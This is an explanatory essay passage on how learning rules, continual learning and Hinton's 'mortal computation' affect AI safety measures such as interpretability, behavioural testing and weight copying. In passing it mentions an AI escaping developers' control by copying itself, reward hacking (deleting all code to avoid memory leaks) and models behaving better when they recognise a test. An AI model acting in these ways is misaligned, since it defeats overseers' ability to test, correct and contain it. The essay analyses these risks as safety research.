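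In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that continual learning would seriously weaken interpretability as a safeguard. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned and reasoned much like the brain would keep changing its goals and its picture of the world, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again. A company that did this could lose out to a less careful competitor that let its system run uninterrupted. The same argument applies to behavioural tests, which also become outdated when the model changes.

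Developers can still freeze a model's weights after training, whichever learning rule they used. Kerjan and colleagues, for example, trained their ImageNet network by equilibrium propagation and then tested it with fixed weights. Developers can also let a model trained by backpropagation keep learning after release. Continual learning is therefore the developer's choice under either kind of rule, and a local rule mainly makes it easier.

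This reply doesn't address Byrnes's point about competition. If a model that learned on the job were much more useful, companies would be reluctant to freeze it. They could compromise by letting it learn for a limited period, then freezing and retesting it before release, but this would lose some of the benefit and require repeated tests. Analog hardware adds another difficulty, because its behaviour can drift even when nobody is training it, as happened with the optical device used by Wang and colleagues.

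### Mortal computation and copying

A developer can copy a digital model's weights to millions of machines and expect nearly the same behaviour from all of them. A test of one copy is therefore good evidence about the rest.

In the 2022 paper on forward-forward learning, Hinton proposed saving energy by giving up the ability to copy a network's weights exactly from one device to another. He called this mortal computation, because what the network has learned dies with its hardware. Manufacturers could make cheap analog devices whose connections and nonlinearities varied in unknown ways, and each device would learn weights that suited its own hardware. Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

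The two-weight network shows why copying weights between devices would fail. Backpropagation trained it to weights of about 0.91 and 1.10, which give an output of 1. On a device whose hidden unit passes on only 70% of its activity, the same weights would give 0.70. The device could learn to compensate, but its new weights would be wrong for the original hardware. Small differences also compound with depth. If each of ten layers passed on 95% of its activity, only about 60% of the signal would reach the output.

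Developers would therefore learn less about other devices from testing one. They could test a random sample, as manufacturers do with other products. If all 300 devices in a sample passed, developers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch would fail. But in a batch of a million, 1% is 10,000 devices, and they might fail in different ways.

Skills would pass from one device to another by distillation, which, as Hinton notes, transfers a function only approximately. Two devices might agree on the examples used for distillation but behave differently on rare inputs, including those that matter most for safety. Faults would also be harder to correct, because developers would have to retrain each mortal device separately, whereas they can fix a digital model once and distribute the new weights.

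Mortal computation could also improve security. Someone who stole a device's weights could not simply run them on other hardware, and an AI system that tried to escape its developers' control could not easily copy itself to another machine. The protection would be incomplete, because anyone who could query the device enough could try to distil its skills into another model.

In *Hinton*, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) doubts that copying would be as hard as Hinton suggests. Someone could scan the chip, use a trained AI system to convert the scan for another device, and then improve the copy by distillation. The copy would still be inexact, but might be closer than distillation alone could achieve. One commenter doubts that companies would give up copying unless mortal devices were several orders of magnitude cheaper to use. The gears to ascension replies that most of the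 benefit comes from computing where the weights are stored, which does not require devices that can't be copied.

The difficulty of copying a network comes from the hardware, not the learning rule. Kerjan and colleagues trained their network on ordinary graphics processors, so developers could copy its weights as easily as those of any other digital model. A network trained by backpropagation would also become hard to copy if it later adapted to the quirks of an analog chip.

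### Problems that remain under any rule

Changing the learning rule wouldn't help developers choose a better objective. Byrnes says the source code of a future brain-like AI would have a "reward function slot" where programmers could put whatever they wanted. No one yet knows what to put there to make the system care about people. A better learning rule would make such a system more effective at earning its reward, even if the reward was a poor measure of what its developers wanted.

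This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimise it. If a programmer asks for a file without memory leaks, an AI system could meet the request by deleting all the code. Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a clever solution from an exploited loophole, so a system good at finding one will also find the other. Human feedback has a similar weakness, because raters may prefer answers that sound convincing to correct ones.

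Byrnes thinks current language models often follow instructions sensibly because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would lack this advantage. If Byrnes is right, the balance between imitation and reward matters more for alignment than how a network computes its weight changes. Developers could shift that balance under any learning rule that works with both kinds of objective.

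Behavioural tests also have limits that don't depend on the learning rule. Developers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.
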